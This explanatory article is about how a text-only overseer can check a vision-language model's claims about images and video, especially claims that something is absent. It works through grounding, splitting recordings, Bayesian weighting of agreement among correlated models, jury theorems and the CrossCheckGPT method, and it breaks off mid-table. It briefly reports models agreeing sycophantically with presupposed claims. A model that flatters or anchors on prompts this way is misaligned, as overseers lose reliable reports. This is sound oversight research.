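# Checking claims about images and recordings by agreement among models and sensors

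## Which claims about an image or recording cannot be checked by pointing?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes text with images or video and answers in text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, draft X-ray reports and search camera footage. Some answers are wrong, and these usually read as smoothly as the right ones. The overseer is the person or model that must judge a VLM's answer without seeing or hearing the input. The overseer may be a blind user, a manager with no time to watch a recording, or a language model that accepts only text.

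Adhikari and Lapata (2025) set up the last of these cases in *Debating for Better Reasoning*. Two VLMs argued for different answers to a question about an image, and a text-only model picked the winner from their descriptions and arguments. In earlier experiments of this type, debaters argued about a written story and could quote passages for the judge to read, but a text-only judge cannot see the part of an image that a debater points to.

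Inside a VLM, a vision encoder turns the image into numbers that the language part takes as input. In the chest X-ray model from *MAIRA-2* (Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues, 2024), the encoder divides an image of 518 by 518 pixels into 1,369 squares and passes on a string of numbers for each. The language part has a language prior, a tendency to answer from what is usually true rather than from the input. Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection*, list strong language priors among the possible causes of hallucination, which they define as output that conflicts with the input or with established knowledge about the world. That definition covers a report that a room is empty when a man is standing in it, as well as a report of a man who is not there.

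A captioner, often itself a VLM, describes an image without answering a particular question. A detector lists the objects it finds, each with a label and a box around it. *ALOHa* (Petryk, Chan and colleagues, 2024) uses a detector to check a captioner. A language model extracts the visible objects from a caption, and the method compares them with the detector's list and with reference captions.

Suppose a VLM processes a six-hour night video of a storeroom and reports that no one entered. The overseer cannot watch the video. What could the overseer ask for?

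### How pointing works

Many claims can be grounded, which means tied to a region or time span of the input that can be checked separately. If the model had reported that a man opened the door at 02:14, the overseer could ask for ten seconds of video around that time, rather than review all six hours, and pass them to a colleague or a second model with the neutral question "What happens here?"

*ZoomGain* (2026) has a worked example with still images. A generated caption gave the number on a race car as 3. Software cropped the picture to the number, and two models each answered a question about the crop ten times. Every answer was 8. The procedure keeps a caption detail only if each model matches it in at least six of ten answers, so it rejected the 3. It also rejected "silver" as the color of a white door handle.

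Part of the gain comes from not having to search. *LOCI* (Bousselham, Caron and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older Google model, on 191 questions about complex images. The model answered 83.8% correctly from the full image and 98.2% when it also received crops of the right places. The paper's own method, in which one copy of the model chooses crops and another judges whether they suffice, reached 92.7%. When the judging copy could also read the first copy's explanation, accuracy fell to 87.2%, below the 89.2% reached with no judge. So the second reader should give a blind report, one made before it has seen the claim under test or any other source's answer. The paper is inconsistent about whether the judging copy also saw the full image, so the experiment is better evidence for hiding the explanation than for hiding the rest of the picture.

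But a box only shows where to look, and it doesn't help the overseer until someone checks what is inside it. Models will also produce a box for almost anything. Kołodziejczyk, Presta and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Query-Insensitive Behavior in Spatio-Temporal Video Grounding*, gave video-grounding models unrelated descriptions, or none at all, and still got plausible regions and time spans. *Learning to Refuse* (2025) reports the same behavior in earlier models that locate events in time, and trains models to decline such requests. In Bannur and colleagues' tests on one set of X-rays, 69% of the correct sentences with boxes had the box in the right place, but only about a third of all sentences with boxes were correct and had the box in the right place.

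Checking the regions a model points to also takes time. In *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had one radiologist review 100 machine-written reports alongside the X-rays, then review them again two weeks later with a record of the regions the model had inspected. The radiologist found errors in 8 reports the first time and 11 the second, while the median review time rose from 24.5 to 42.5 seconds. The increase of three reports is weak evidence that the record helped, since the radiologist might have found more errors on a second reading anyway.

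### Claims with no single place to look

A claim about an image or recording is unlocalizable if no single region or time span is enough to settle it. The storeroom video could prompt at least five kinds of unlocalizable claims.

| Kind of claim | Example | What one region or moment leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Absence | "No one entered." | All the other moments |
| Quality of the whole scene | "The picture is too grainy to use"; "The mood is tense." | The rest of the scene, and how to judge it |
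| Total over a long recording | "The door opened twelve times." | Openings missing from the list |
| Pattern spread over time | "The light flickered more often towards morning." | How distant moments compare |
| Comparison with a norm | "Nothing unusual happened." | What is usual in this storeroom |

In radiology, Bannur and colleagues define a grounded report as a list of sentences, each describing at most one observation and having zero or more boxes on the image. Their rules require no box for "No pneumothorax" (no air between lung and chest wall), "Lungs are clear" or "Diffuse opacity". The first two are claims of absence or normality, and the third describes something present but with no specific location.

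*PadChest-GR* (Coelho de Castro, Bustos and colleagues, 2024) covers 4,555 chest X-ray studies, with 7,037 sentences about findings that are present and 3,422 about findings that are absent. Radiologists drew boxes only for findings that were present, and were told to draw none where a diffuse finding would fill more than half the image. The 11.7% of present findings left without a box were often conditions such as low bone density or over-inflated lungs. Drawing a box around the whole X-ray would not make such a finding easier to check, because the question about the boxed area would be the same as the original question.

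Claims about mood and picture quality have the same difficulty, and two viewers may also disagree about the standard for judging them. Some claims about a scene can be checked by pointing. Chen and colleagues count a wrong spatial relation, such as "to the left of" for "to the right of", as a scene-level hallucination, but a crop containing both objects will usually show whether the relation is correct.

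Totals look easier, because a model can supply a timestamp for each event. The timestamps let the overseer check that each listed opening of the door took place. They do not show that the list is complete, so inside "twelve times" sits a claim of absence: the door did not open at any other moment. The list may also have little to do with the total. Baskar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *The Low-Frequency Trap*, made 24-second synthetic clips of simple events and asked Gemini 3.6 Flash for a count and the times. On clips of a ball bouncing off walls, raising the sampling rate from one frame per second to four lifted the share of correct counts from 19.6% to 29.3%. The score for matching the reported times to the real ones, which penalises both invented and missed events, dropped from 36.6% to 3.7%. With the denser frames, nearly all the correct counts came with timestamps that did not support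 them. An overseer who accepted the count because a list came with it would have been relying on luck. (These are artificial clips, some with several events a second. A storeroom door is a gentler test.)

Checking a claim about a pattern of events over time also requires a complete list of the events, which can then be compared. For example, if the time of every flicker in a recording is known, we can calculate whether the flickers became more frequent. Checking a slow change with no separate events, such as a room gradually filling with haze, requires comparing frames that are far apart in time.

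Claims that compare something with a norm depend on information outside the recording. Coelho de Castro and colleagues class "Heart size is normal" as a negative finding, and a box can show the heart but not the range of normal heart sizes. "Nothing unusual happened" is even harder to check, because it doesn't name anything to search for. *Absence is Presence* (2026) points out that most existing tests of negation cover only whether a named thing is absent or a given negative statement is correct. Noticing unprompted that something important is missing is a different task. Radiologists routinely make such open-ended claims. Of the PadChest-GR reports with any negative sentence, 84.4% have exactly one, typically some version of "no other significant findings".

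### Why absence is the hardest case

"Someone entered" is true if a person enters at any moment, so one good frame can prove it. "No one entered" is true only if no one enters at any moment, so one good frame can refute it. The VLM cannot prove this second claim by pointing to a frame, because nearly every frame would show the same empty room even if someone had entered.

A box can still mark the area that was searched. In an example from *CURE* (2026), a model attaches the sentence "No acute osseous abnormalities" to a box around the left collarbone. This helps a second reader, who now has one bone to inspect instead of a whole chest. But unlike with a box that marks a finding, the reader must search everything inside it, and a finding just outside it would not contradict the sentence.

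The overseer cannot recognise negative claims by the word "no", because some are phrased positively. *Reporting Practice Matters* (2026) notes that radiologists write both "no pneumothorax" and "pleural spaces are clear". "The storeroom stayed empty" is also a negative claim.

An overseer who reads only text could check whether a full description of the video mentions a person, but that step is badly defined, as Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) show in *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph*. One model looked at a chest X-ray and filled in a checklist of twelve findings, leaving some out. A second model, which never saw the X-ray, used the checklist to judge sentences. It was unclear how this model should treat "no pleural effusion" (no fluid around the lung) when the checklist did not mention effusion. Among cases where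 the sentence agreed with the patient's record, Gemma-3-4B accepted it 1% of the time and Phi-4-mini 97% of the time, with other checking models in between.

Vosoughi and colleagues also tried marking every unmentioned finding as absent. All the checkers except Gemma-3-4B then accepted at least 97% of the correct negative sentences and roughly 90% or more of the incorrect ones. The rule made these checkers agree by making them accept nearly everything. The exact rates are uncertain because the labels came from written reports rather than a fresh reading of the images, but a few wrong labels would not explain a spread from 1% to 97%. The overseer can use a description as evidence that nobody entered only if it states that its author looked for people, and where.

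Models can also misreport an absence that is in plain view. *MissingBench-Verified* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested ten VLMs on pictures of familiar objects with an expected part removed. The models repeatedly reported the part as present, in some cases against evidence from an external tool. The paper calls its test set a compact diagnostic and makes no claim about how common the error is elsewhere. If a language prior causes the error, the storeroom poses the opposite problem. Storerooms are usually empty at night, so a model relying on that prior would report that no one entered, and would nearly always be right.

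### Splitting the six hours

Some claims that cannot be checked by pointing can be split into claims about specific parts of the image or recording. For a six-hour video, "no person is visible in the video" is equivalent to 360 claims of the form "no person is visible in minute *k*". A separate reader can check each claim, and a wrong one can be refuted without examining the other minutes.

Processing the whole night takes a moderate amount of computing. Google's *Video understanding*, the documentation for its Gemini models, gives a default of one frame per second, or 21,600 frames for six hours. Google Cloud's *Video understanding* lists a default of 70 tokens (units of model input) per frame, which brings the total to about 1.5 million tokens. The recording has to be split anyway, since Google Cloud also lists limits of roughly 45 minutes for a video with sound and an hour for one without.

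Human attention is the scarcer resource. Watching all 360 clips takes six hours, which the overseer could not spare. Watching 20 clips at random takes 20 minutes, but if an intruder appears in only one clip, the chance of picking it is under 6%. Spot checks are a good way to estimate how often a model errs, but they will probably miss a single event.

Using a model to check the clips brings a different problem. Suppose it wrongly reports a person in 1% of empty clips. Over 360 empty clips, that means 3.6 false alarms on average and, if the errors are independent, a 97% chance of at least one. This is tolerable because each alarm has a timestamp and someone can check it in a minute. Misses are harder to fix. If the model misses a person in one in ten clips that contain one, and the intruder appears in a single clip, the night is wrongly judged empty one time in ten, and none of the 360 answers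 shows which clip to recheck.

Even when every answer about the sampled frames is correct, a person may have crossed a doorway unseen between two frames taken a second apart. *Shot-Aware Frame Sampling for Video Understanding* (2026) notes that evenly spaced frames under-represent short events, which matters most in the search for anomalies. Sampling more frames helps only partly, because a model can receive the necessary evidence and still answer incorrectly. In an audit for *Moment-Video* (2026), human reviewers judged that eight frames per second captured the necessary evidence in at least 278 of 300 test cases for each of four open-weight models, yet the models answered only 21% to 32% of those cases correctly. The questions included counting and temporal reasoning, which are harder than spotting a person.

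An overseer also needs to check how much of the recording the model examined. Some Gemini models offer an "agentic" mode in which the model loads only the parts of a video that it selects. Google recommends the fixed-rate mode for tasks that need frame-level precision across the entire clip, and checking that no one entered is such a task. The agentic mode logs each request for a segment, so an overseer who reads only text can at least find out if a verdict on six hours of video is based on only forty minutes of it.

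A video also may not show everything in the room. If a second door behind the shelves is out of the camera's view, 360 statements about the footage can all be correct and that door will still be unchecked.

The other kinds of claim are harder to divide among clips. Totals can be added across clips, provided that an event on a boundary is counted only once. Claims about what is normal may be impossible to check one clip at a time. A van passing the window looks ordinary in any one minute, even if its passing every twenty minutes until dawn is unusual.

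### Asking a second source

When pointing can't settle a claim and splitting leaves too much of it unchecked, the overseer can look for corroboration, which is support from a second source that reports on the same input or event. The panel is the set of sources whose reports the overseer compares. For the storeroom, it might consist of the first VLM, a second VLM given the same video, a detector that searches each frame for people, and a contact switch on the door. The overseer can compare all their outputs as text.

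Disagreement is easier to check than agreement. If the detector marks a person at 03:12, the overseer again has a timestamp and can have someone look at it. If the panel agrees that no one entered, there is no particular moment to check, and the strength of the evidence depends on how likely the panel would have been to give the same reports if someone had entered.

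## How much should agreement among models raise an overseer's confidence?

Suppose three models each process the storeroom video and report that no one entered. The overseer can use Bayes' rule to update their confidence in that claim. They multiply their initial odds that it is true by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the three reports are if no one entered than if someone did.

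Suppose each model reports "no one entered" on 90% of the nights when no one did and on 10% of the nights when someone did. One such report has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, so an overseer who began with even odds now has odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% probability, that no one entered.

With three reports, the overseer also needs to know how correlated the models' errors are. The simplest assumption is conditional independence, which means that once we know whether the claim is true, one model's report gives no further information about another's. The probabilities then multiply, so all three models report "no one entered" on 0.9³ = 72.9% of empty nights and on 0.1³ = 0.1% of nights with an intruder. The ratio is 9³ = 729, so their agreement raises a 50% probability that no one entered to 99.9%.

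The likelihood ratio depends on how often a model gives an answer when it is true and how often it gives the same answer when it is false, so the model's overall accuracy is a poor substitute. A model that answers "no one entered" every night from its language prior may be highly accurate if entries are rare, but its likelihood ratio is 1, and agreement among ten such models does not change the overseer's odds.

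### When the models fail together

Many conditions could make every model miss the same intruder, such as dark clothes in an unlit corner. Suppose such conditions make all three models miss on 5% of the nights with an intruder, and the models miss independently on the other 95%. If each model's overall miss rate is still 10%, it must miss the intruder on 0.05 / 0.95 = 5.3% of those other nights. The probability that all three miss is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³, or about 5.01%.

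If errors on empty nights remain independent, the three models still agree on 72.9% of those nights. The likelihood ratio is now 0.729 / 0.0501, or about 14.5, which raises even odds to a probability of 94%. The second and third models add four percentage points to the 90% from one model. An overseer who tested the models one at a time would notice no difference, because each has the same error rates as before.

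Shared failures limit how much unanimous agreement can raise confidence, however many models agree. Let *c* be the shared failure rate, the share of false claims that every model wrongly accepts. If the claim "no one entered" is false, the models all support it with probability at least *c*. If it is true, they do so with probability at most 1. The likelihood ratio of unanimous agreement therefore cannot exceed 1/*c*. When *c* is 5%, the ratio is at most 20, which can raise an overseer's confidence from 50% to at most 95.2%.

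The table gives the ratio for panels of different sizes, with each model's own error rates set at 10%. The two right-hand columns both assume a 5% shared failure rate but differ in what the failure does.

| Models that all say "no one entered" | Independent errors | Shared failure makes every model miss | Shared failure makes the room look empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 81 | 15.4 | 18.5 |
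| 3 | 729 | 14.5 | 19.9 |
| 5 | 59,049 | 11.8 | 20.0 |
| 10 | 3.5 billion | 7.0 | 20.0 |

In the third column, ten agreeing models are weaker evidence than one. Each model raises a false alarm on 10% of empty nights, so all ten should report an empty room on only 35% of those nights, which makes perfect agreement a little suspicious. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analyse this effect in archaeology, legal evidence and the tests cryptographers use to find prime numbers. They conclude that even a low rate of systemic failure makes high confidence very hard to reach, and that some analyses of the prime-number tests understate the false-negative rate by a factor of up to 2⁸⁰.

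In the last column, the video does not show the intruder, so the models respond as they would to an empty room, including the usual false alarms. The ratio rises and levels off near 20. In this version the ceiling applies to every pattern of reports, unanimous or not, because any pattern that occurs on empty nights occurs at least *c* times as often on nights with an intruder.

In the third column's version, if two models report that no one entered and the third reports a person, the ratio is about 32. Oddly, this is higher than when all three models agree, because a shared failure in this version never leaves one model disagreeing with the others. The result depends entirely on the assumption that a shared failure affects every model, so an overseer would be unwise to treat a dissenting report as reassuring.

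Even very small values of *c* matter. If the three models fail together on one intruder night in a thousand, the ratio falls from 729 to about 370, because this shared failure is roughly as probable as three independent misses. An overseer who relies on 729 is therefore assuming that shared failures are much rarer than one in a thousand, and few overseers have the recordings of thousands of break-ins needed to check this.

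Even odds are also a strange starting point for a storeroom. If someone enters on one night in 100, the prior odds that it stayed empty are 99 to 1. If three models with a 5% shared failure rate agree that it stayed empty, the probability of an intruder falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,440. With independent errors, it would fall to about 1 in 72,000. The overseer can be more than 99.9% confident in both cases, but the remaining risk is fifty times larger with shared failures, which matters if the storeroom holds something valuable.

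### Condorcet's theorem and correlated votes

The hope that a group of mediocre judges can be reliable goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it for a choice between two answers. If each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and the voters are right or wrong independently, then the probability that the majority is right rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 1. If independent voters are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right 97.2% of the time with three voters and 99.1% with five.

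According to the entry, it is a common mistake to treat votes as independent just because no voter influences another. Secret ballots prevent influence, but voters may still share evidence, concepts or distracting surroundings, which usually make them right or wrong together. The same is true of models that report without seeing one another's answers, since they may all be judging footage of the same dark corner.

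The voters' errors might be independent if we hold constant everything they share, such as the lighting, the camera angle and where the intruder stood. But under some of those conditions each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, and a larger group is then more likely to reach the wrong answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a revised theorem that allows for this. It assumes that, for any given margin, conditions help the voters by that margin at least as often as they hinder them by it. Larger groups still do better, but the probability of a correct majority approaches the probability that conditions favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither answer. This limit is below 1 if conditions sometimes mislead.

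Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, prove a similar result for juries. As the jury grows, the probability of a correct verdict approaches the probability that the shared evidence is not misleading. If the standard for "reasonable doubt" is strict enough, no jury can meet it, however large. The same limit applies to the storeroom panel when all its models work from one video. With the 5% shared failure, three models voting by majority miss 5.8% of intruders, and adding more models cannot bring that below 5%.

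Copying makes votes correlated too. In a classical model of dependent voting, each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise decides alone. Suppose the second and third models are given the first model's answer and each copies it half the time. All three output "no one entered" with probability 0.9 × 0.95² on empty nights and 0.1 × 0.55² on nights with an intruder. The ratio is about 27, compared with 729 if the models answered independently. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) takes first steps towards translating this model into covariances and correlation coefficients, so that results about one kind of dependence carry over to the other. In the example, each follower's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the leader's and 0.25 with the other follower's.

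Ladha's papers of the 1990s are the usual reference for juries with correlated votes. Ladha described dependence through correlations between pairs of jurors and proved theorems in which more independence gives better majority decisions. Good results for large juries then require both competent jurors and a limit on the average correlation between their votes. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) points out that there is little point in adding voters if the votes are highly correlated, because they will vote the same way.

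Majority voting also counts a poor model as much as a good one, which is a weakness even when the models' errors are independent. If one model is right 90% of the time and two independent models are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 79% of the time. The overseer would do better to use the first model alone. Bayes' rule avoids this problem by giving each report its own likelihood ratio, here 9 for the good model and 1.5 for each weak one. The weak reports can then add a little information without outvoting the strong one.

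### The effective number of votes

A correlation is hard to interpret by itself, so researchers often convert it into an effective number of votes: the number of independent sources that would carry as much information as the actual panel. The usual formula compares variances. Score each of *n* models 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and suppose all have the same accuracy *p*. Each score has variance *v* = *p*(1 − *p*). If *r* is the mean correlation between two models' scores, which equals the mean correlation of their errors, each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs adds *rv* on average to the variance of the total:

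variance of the total = *nv* + *n*(*n* − 1)*rv* = *nv*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the panel's average score. For *m* independent models, the variance of the average is *v*/*m*. The two are equal when

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The effective number of votes, *m*, falls from the full panel size when the mean correlation *r* is 0 to one when *r* is 1. For values in between, *m* approaches 1/*r* as the panel grows, so a thousand models with a mean correlation of 0.5 count as about two independent models.

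In the storeroom example with the shared failure, the models' errors on nights with an intruder have a correlation of 0.47, so the three models count as 1.5 effective votes and an unlimited number would count as 2.1. Using this formula keeps an overseer from treating three reports as three separate pieces of evidence, but it still overstates the strength of the evidence here. If an overseer gave every effective vote the single-model ratio of 9, the combined ratio for three models would be about 30, twice the true figure of 14.5. For an unlimited panel it would be about 103, five times the ceiling.

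The weight of unanimous agreement depends on the all-wrong rate, the share of cases in which every model is wrong at once. Pairwise correlations do not determine this rate, so summarising the panel by pairs can mislead an overseer. If three models each have a 10% miss rate and the correlation between each pair's errors is 0.47, all three could miss together on anywhere from 0.5% to 5.3% of nights with an intruder, depending on how the pairs of errors overlap. The likelihood ratio of their agreement could therefore range from about 14 to about 139.

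The formula also doesn't show which errors are correlated. In the example, the models share misses but not false alarms. An overseer who pooled equal numbers of empty and non-empty nights would calculate a correlation of 0.24 and count the panel as two effective votes. But for the claim that no one entered, only the correlation of misses limits the value of agreement, and the pooled figure understates it.

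*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses the same formula to predict the accuracy of majority votes by teams of language models. It assumes the number of correct votes follows a bell curve, and calls the result an approximation. For the storeroom, this approximation would put the miss rate of an unlimited panel at 2.6%, about half the true 5%. A bell curve poorly fits a panel that usually catches the intruder almost unanimously but occasionally misses altogether.

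In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) model the shared difficulty directly. They give each language model a hidden score for each question, which combines a component common to all models with a random component of its own, and the model errs when its score falls below a threshold. They prove that even the best possible rule for combining the answers has an error rate of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ), where α is each model's accuracy, ρ is the correlation between hidden scores and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At 90% accuracy and a correlation of 0.55, the average they fitted to twelve text models on medical questions, this minimum is 4.2%. The effective-votes formula uses correlations between errors, so putting these hidden-score correlations into it would give the wrong answer.

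### Is a second source better than asking twice?

So far we have assumed that the overseer knows each model's error rates. Often they don't, and then agreement also gives them evidence about how reliable the sources are. A source that repeats its answer may be right, or it may give that answer every time.

Philosophers of science have studied a general form of this problem. According to the variety-of-evidence thesis, more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly, other things being equal. Two instruments that agree should therefore count for more than one instrument that gives the same result twice.

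Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, found cases where the reverse is true. In their model an instrument is either perfectly reliable, with prior probability *s*, or a randomiser that gives a positive report with probability *a* whatever the truth. When the reports concern the hypothesis directly, the likelihood ratios for two positive reports are:

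- one instrument used twice: 1 + *s* / ((1 − *s*)*a*²)
- two independent instruments: (1 + *s* / ((1 − *s*)*a*))²

The ratio for two devices is larger only if 1 − 2(1 − *a*)(1 − *s*) is greater than zero. For a device that is reliable with probability 0.3 and otherwise goes off at random 20% of the time, two alarms from the same device have a ratio of 11.7, and one alarm from each of two such devices has a ratio of 9.9. A device that goes off at random would rarely do so twice, so the repeated alarm is good evidence that the device works, and in this case that raises the ratio more than using a second device would.

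The counterexample does not apply to the claim that no one entered. An unreliable model watching a quiet storeroom would probably report it empty most nights, so *a* is high. Whenever *a* is at least one half, the expression above is positive for any *s*, and two independent sources are better than one used twice. A second report of the expected answer from the same source does little to show that it can detect anything else.

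Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected to the randomiser because a faulty instrument is often biased in one direction and will repeat the same mistake. In the alarm example, if the faulty device is instead stuck on with probability 0.2 and stuck off otherwise, a second alarm from the same device adds nothing and the ratio stays at 3.1. Alarms from two independent devices still give a ratio of 9.9. With this change, the thesis holds whenever one source is compared with two fully independent ones.

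Asking the same vision-language model ten times, as the *ZoomGain* procedure does with its crops, can expose answers that vary by chance. But if the model misses a man because its vision encoder can't distinguish him from the shelves, it may miss him all ten times.

Philosophers found more exceptions to the thesis when they allowed sources to be partly independent. Claveau found that a small increase in independence could sometimes reduce confirmation, though only when the sources were at least 82% likely to be unreliable. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, then extended the model to hypotheses that scientists test through their consequences. Two independent sources still gave more confirmation than one in their direct comparisons, but testing two different consequences did not always give more than testing the same one twice, even with sources that were probably reliable.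 They call the thesis at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb".

In *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, Landes (2020) traced some of this trouble to Claveau's measure of partial independence, which produces negative probabilities for certain settings. With a simpler linear measure, the failures in Claveau's 2013 model disappear, but those in Bovens and Hartmann's model remain.

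Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, changed the account of reliability again and concluded that assumptions about reliability affect how strongly consistent results support a claim. As Landes summarises their model, reliable sources sometimes err and unreliable ones are biased towards positive reports. In this model, the variety of evidence thesis fails only if a positive report from the biased source would be stronger evidence than one from the reliable source. This is possible in theory, but it would be a peculiar kind of unreliability.

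For the storeroom, this literature mostly supports consulting a second source. It does not justify assuming that the second source is independent, and a different model name is only weak evidence that it is.

### Why disagreement is the firmer signal

If one model reports that no one entered and another reports that someone did, the overseer can conclude that at least one of them is wrong without knowing the models' error rates or the prior odds, or assuming anything about independence. If the models agree, both could be right or both could be wrong, and the overseer needs all three to judge which is more likely.

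The same asymmetry holds for error counts. Suppose two models each judge 360 one-minute clips and disagree on 18 of them. Together they have made at least 18 errors, so one of them has made at least nine. If they agree on all 360 clips, their combined errors could total anywhere from zero to 720.

Models can seem to contradict each other when they only define a word differently. If a man leaned through a doorway and left, two models could describe the event identically and still differ on whether he "entered". The overseer should define such terms before asking the models.

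Disagreement does not show which model is wrong, and a majority vote is a risky way to decide. Suppose two of the three storeroom models are near-copies that always give the same answer. Both answer "no one entered", while the third, whose errors are independent of theirs, reports a person. Treating all three answers as independent gives a likelihood ratio of 9 × 9 / 9 = 9 in favour of an empty room. But the copies' answers should count as one, so the correct ratio is 9 / 9 = 1, which favours neither conclusion. Checking the moment when the third model reported a person is better than voting, though if that report was a false alarm, the rest of the night remains as uncertain as before.

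An overseer who has recordings with known answers can also detect shared errors by checking whether two models disagree less often than they would if their errors were independent. Two models that each miss 10% of intruders should disagree on 18% of the recordings with an intruder if their misses are independent. With the 5% shared failure, they would disagree on only 9.5%.

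## How are descriptions cross-checked with other models, and what do the tests show?

The calculations above assume that each model gives one answer to one question. A VLM given the storeroom video is more likely to return a paragraph, such as "The storeroom stayed empty. A ladder leaned against the left wall, and the light flickered towards morning." Another model's paragraph will mention different things in different words, so software has to turn both paragraphs into items it can count.

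Most methods take similar steps. A language model splits the description into single claims, three in this case. The software collects reports on the same video from other models. Another language model, the judge, then decides whether each report supports each claim. A claim's score is the share of reports that fail to support it, and the overseer treats any claim that scores above a chosen threshold as suspect.

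Errors can enter at the first step, because nobody checks a claim that the split leaves out. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OmniHallu*, had GPT-4.1 split 300 samples and compared its claims with ones people had written. The model's claims covered 96% of the human ones for images, 92% for video and 89% for audio. Splitting also doesn't help with a claim like "The storeroom stayed empty", which remains a single claim about six hours.

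### Blind reports and leading questions

The software can ask another model to describe the video without seeing the claim, or it can show the model the claim and ask whether it is right. Showing the claim takes fewer calls and gets an answer on the point at issue, but it can also sway the model toward agreeing.

Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, measured how much a question's wording affects models' answers about images. For each image they chose an object that would suit the scene but was missing from it, such as a baseball cap at a baseball game. One version of the question was whether the image contained a baseball cap. Another was what logo was on the cap, which presupposed that there was one. Five small open-weight models correctly identified the object as missing 55% to 87% of the time when asked directly, and 5% to 65% of the time when the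 question presupposed it. Poor vision is not the main explanation, because the same models recognised at least 92% of the objects that were present. Larger models may be less affected by the wording.

*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites work that links similar errors in text models to anchoring (undue reliance on information in the prompt) and sycophancy (agreement with a user's assumption despite contrary evidence). Both would affect a question like "The first model found that no one entered. Is that correct?" Khayatan and colleagues tested only planted objects, so the size of the effect for a planted absence, such as "no one entered", is unknown. Asking "Does anyone enter the room in this clip?" avoids the problem because it names the subject without revealing the first model's answer.

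Training can make models better at rejecting false presuppositions, but it sometimes makes them worse at recognising objects that are present. After Khayatan and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B, it rejected 85% of false presuppositions, up from 6%, but recognised only 84% of the objects that were present, down from 95%. In the storeroom, that loss outweighs the gain, because failing to recognise a person is the more serious error. Qwen2-VL-7B's rejection rate rose from 58% to 83%, while its recognition rate fell by only about one percentage point.

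One model's answer can also influence another's. In *A Low-Rank Method for Vision Language Model Hallucination Mitigation in Autonomous Driving*, Long, Guo and colleagues (2025) had three small vision language models describe 300 driving scenes. When the models read each other's captions and revised their own over two rounds, 79% to 82% of the final captions were free of hallucinations. In the other condition, the models didn't see each other's captions. Software converted each caption into a string of numbers representing its meaning, then picked the one closest to the pattern they shared, and 87% of the picks were free of hallucinations. The paper reports that debating models often dropped details to avoid disagreement. However, the second method had ten captions to choose from while each debate revised one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the captions.

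Picking the most typical caption would also work badly for the storeroom. If nine captions describe an empty room and the tenth mentions a man by the shelves, the method discards the tenth because it differs most from the others, even though it is the one the overseer most needs to see.

### CrossCheckGPT

*CrossCheckGPT* (2024) compared blind reports with direct questions on text, images, video and sound. The models it used, such as LLaVA-1.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now old, but its formulas set out the method clearly. The method's premise is that independent models are unlikely to invent the same false detail.

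In the explicit version, each evidence model *j* writes *N*ⱼ blind descriptions of the input. For each sentence under test, the judge reads one description at a time and answers yes or no to whether it supports the sentence. Let *x*ⱼₙ be 0 for yes and 1 for no, and let *η*ⱼ be the weight given to model *j*:

explicit score = Σⱼ *η*ⱼ Σₙ *x*ⱼₙ / Σⱼ *η*ⱼ*N*ⱼ

With equal weights, a sentence's score is the share of descriptions that fail to support it. If 24 of 30 descriptions fail to support the sentence about the ladder, its score is 0.8.

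In the implicit version, each evidence model receives the sentence with a warning that it might be inaccurate, and lists possible errors. The judge reads the list and decides whether the sentence contains an error, which sets *y*ⱼ to 1 or 0:

implicit score = Σⱼ *η*ⱼ*y*ⱼ

Averaging over all of a model's sentences gives the model's own score, where lower is better.

The weights depend on self-consistency. Let *S*ⱼ be the average share of a model's own repeated descriptions that fail to support its sentences. Then

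*η*ⱼ = exp(−*S*ⱼ/*T*) / Σₖ exp(−*S*ₖ/*T*)

where *T* controls how sharply the weights differ. At *T* = 0.1, the setting for the video tests, a model with an *S* of 20% gets about 7.4 times the weight of one with 40%. But a model that reports an empty storeroom every night from its language prior is perfectly consistent, so this formula would give it the most weight.

The weights also don't account for how similar the models are, a limitation noted in the paper. In its text experiments, a panel built only on Llama 2 gave fewer hallucination marks to Vicuna, a related model, than to Mistral. A panel built only on Mistral reversed the order, and a mixed panel gave the two nearly the same number.

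For videos with sound, *CrossCheckGPT* scores each sentence against descriptions of the picture and descriptions of the audio, then keeps the lower score:

combined score = min(audio score, visual score)

Keeping the lower score is reasonable for a sentence about a man explaining a skateboard trick, which either the visual or the audio descriptions might support. But an overseer checking a claim that something was absent should keep the higher score. Suppose the visual descriptions support "no one entered", for a score of 0.1, while the audio descriptions mention footsteps, for a score of 0.9. Keeping the lower score would give a combined score of 0.1, and the footsteps would have no effect.

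The table shows how closely the weighted scores matched various references, using rank correlations in the rows for whole systems and ordinary correlations in the others. UniHD is a checker that uses outside tools such as object detectors.

| Test | Self-consistency | UniHD | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
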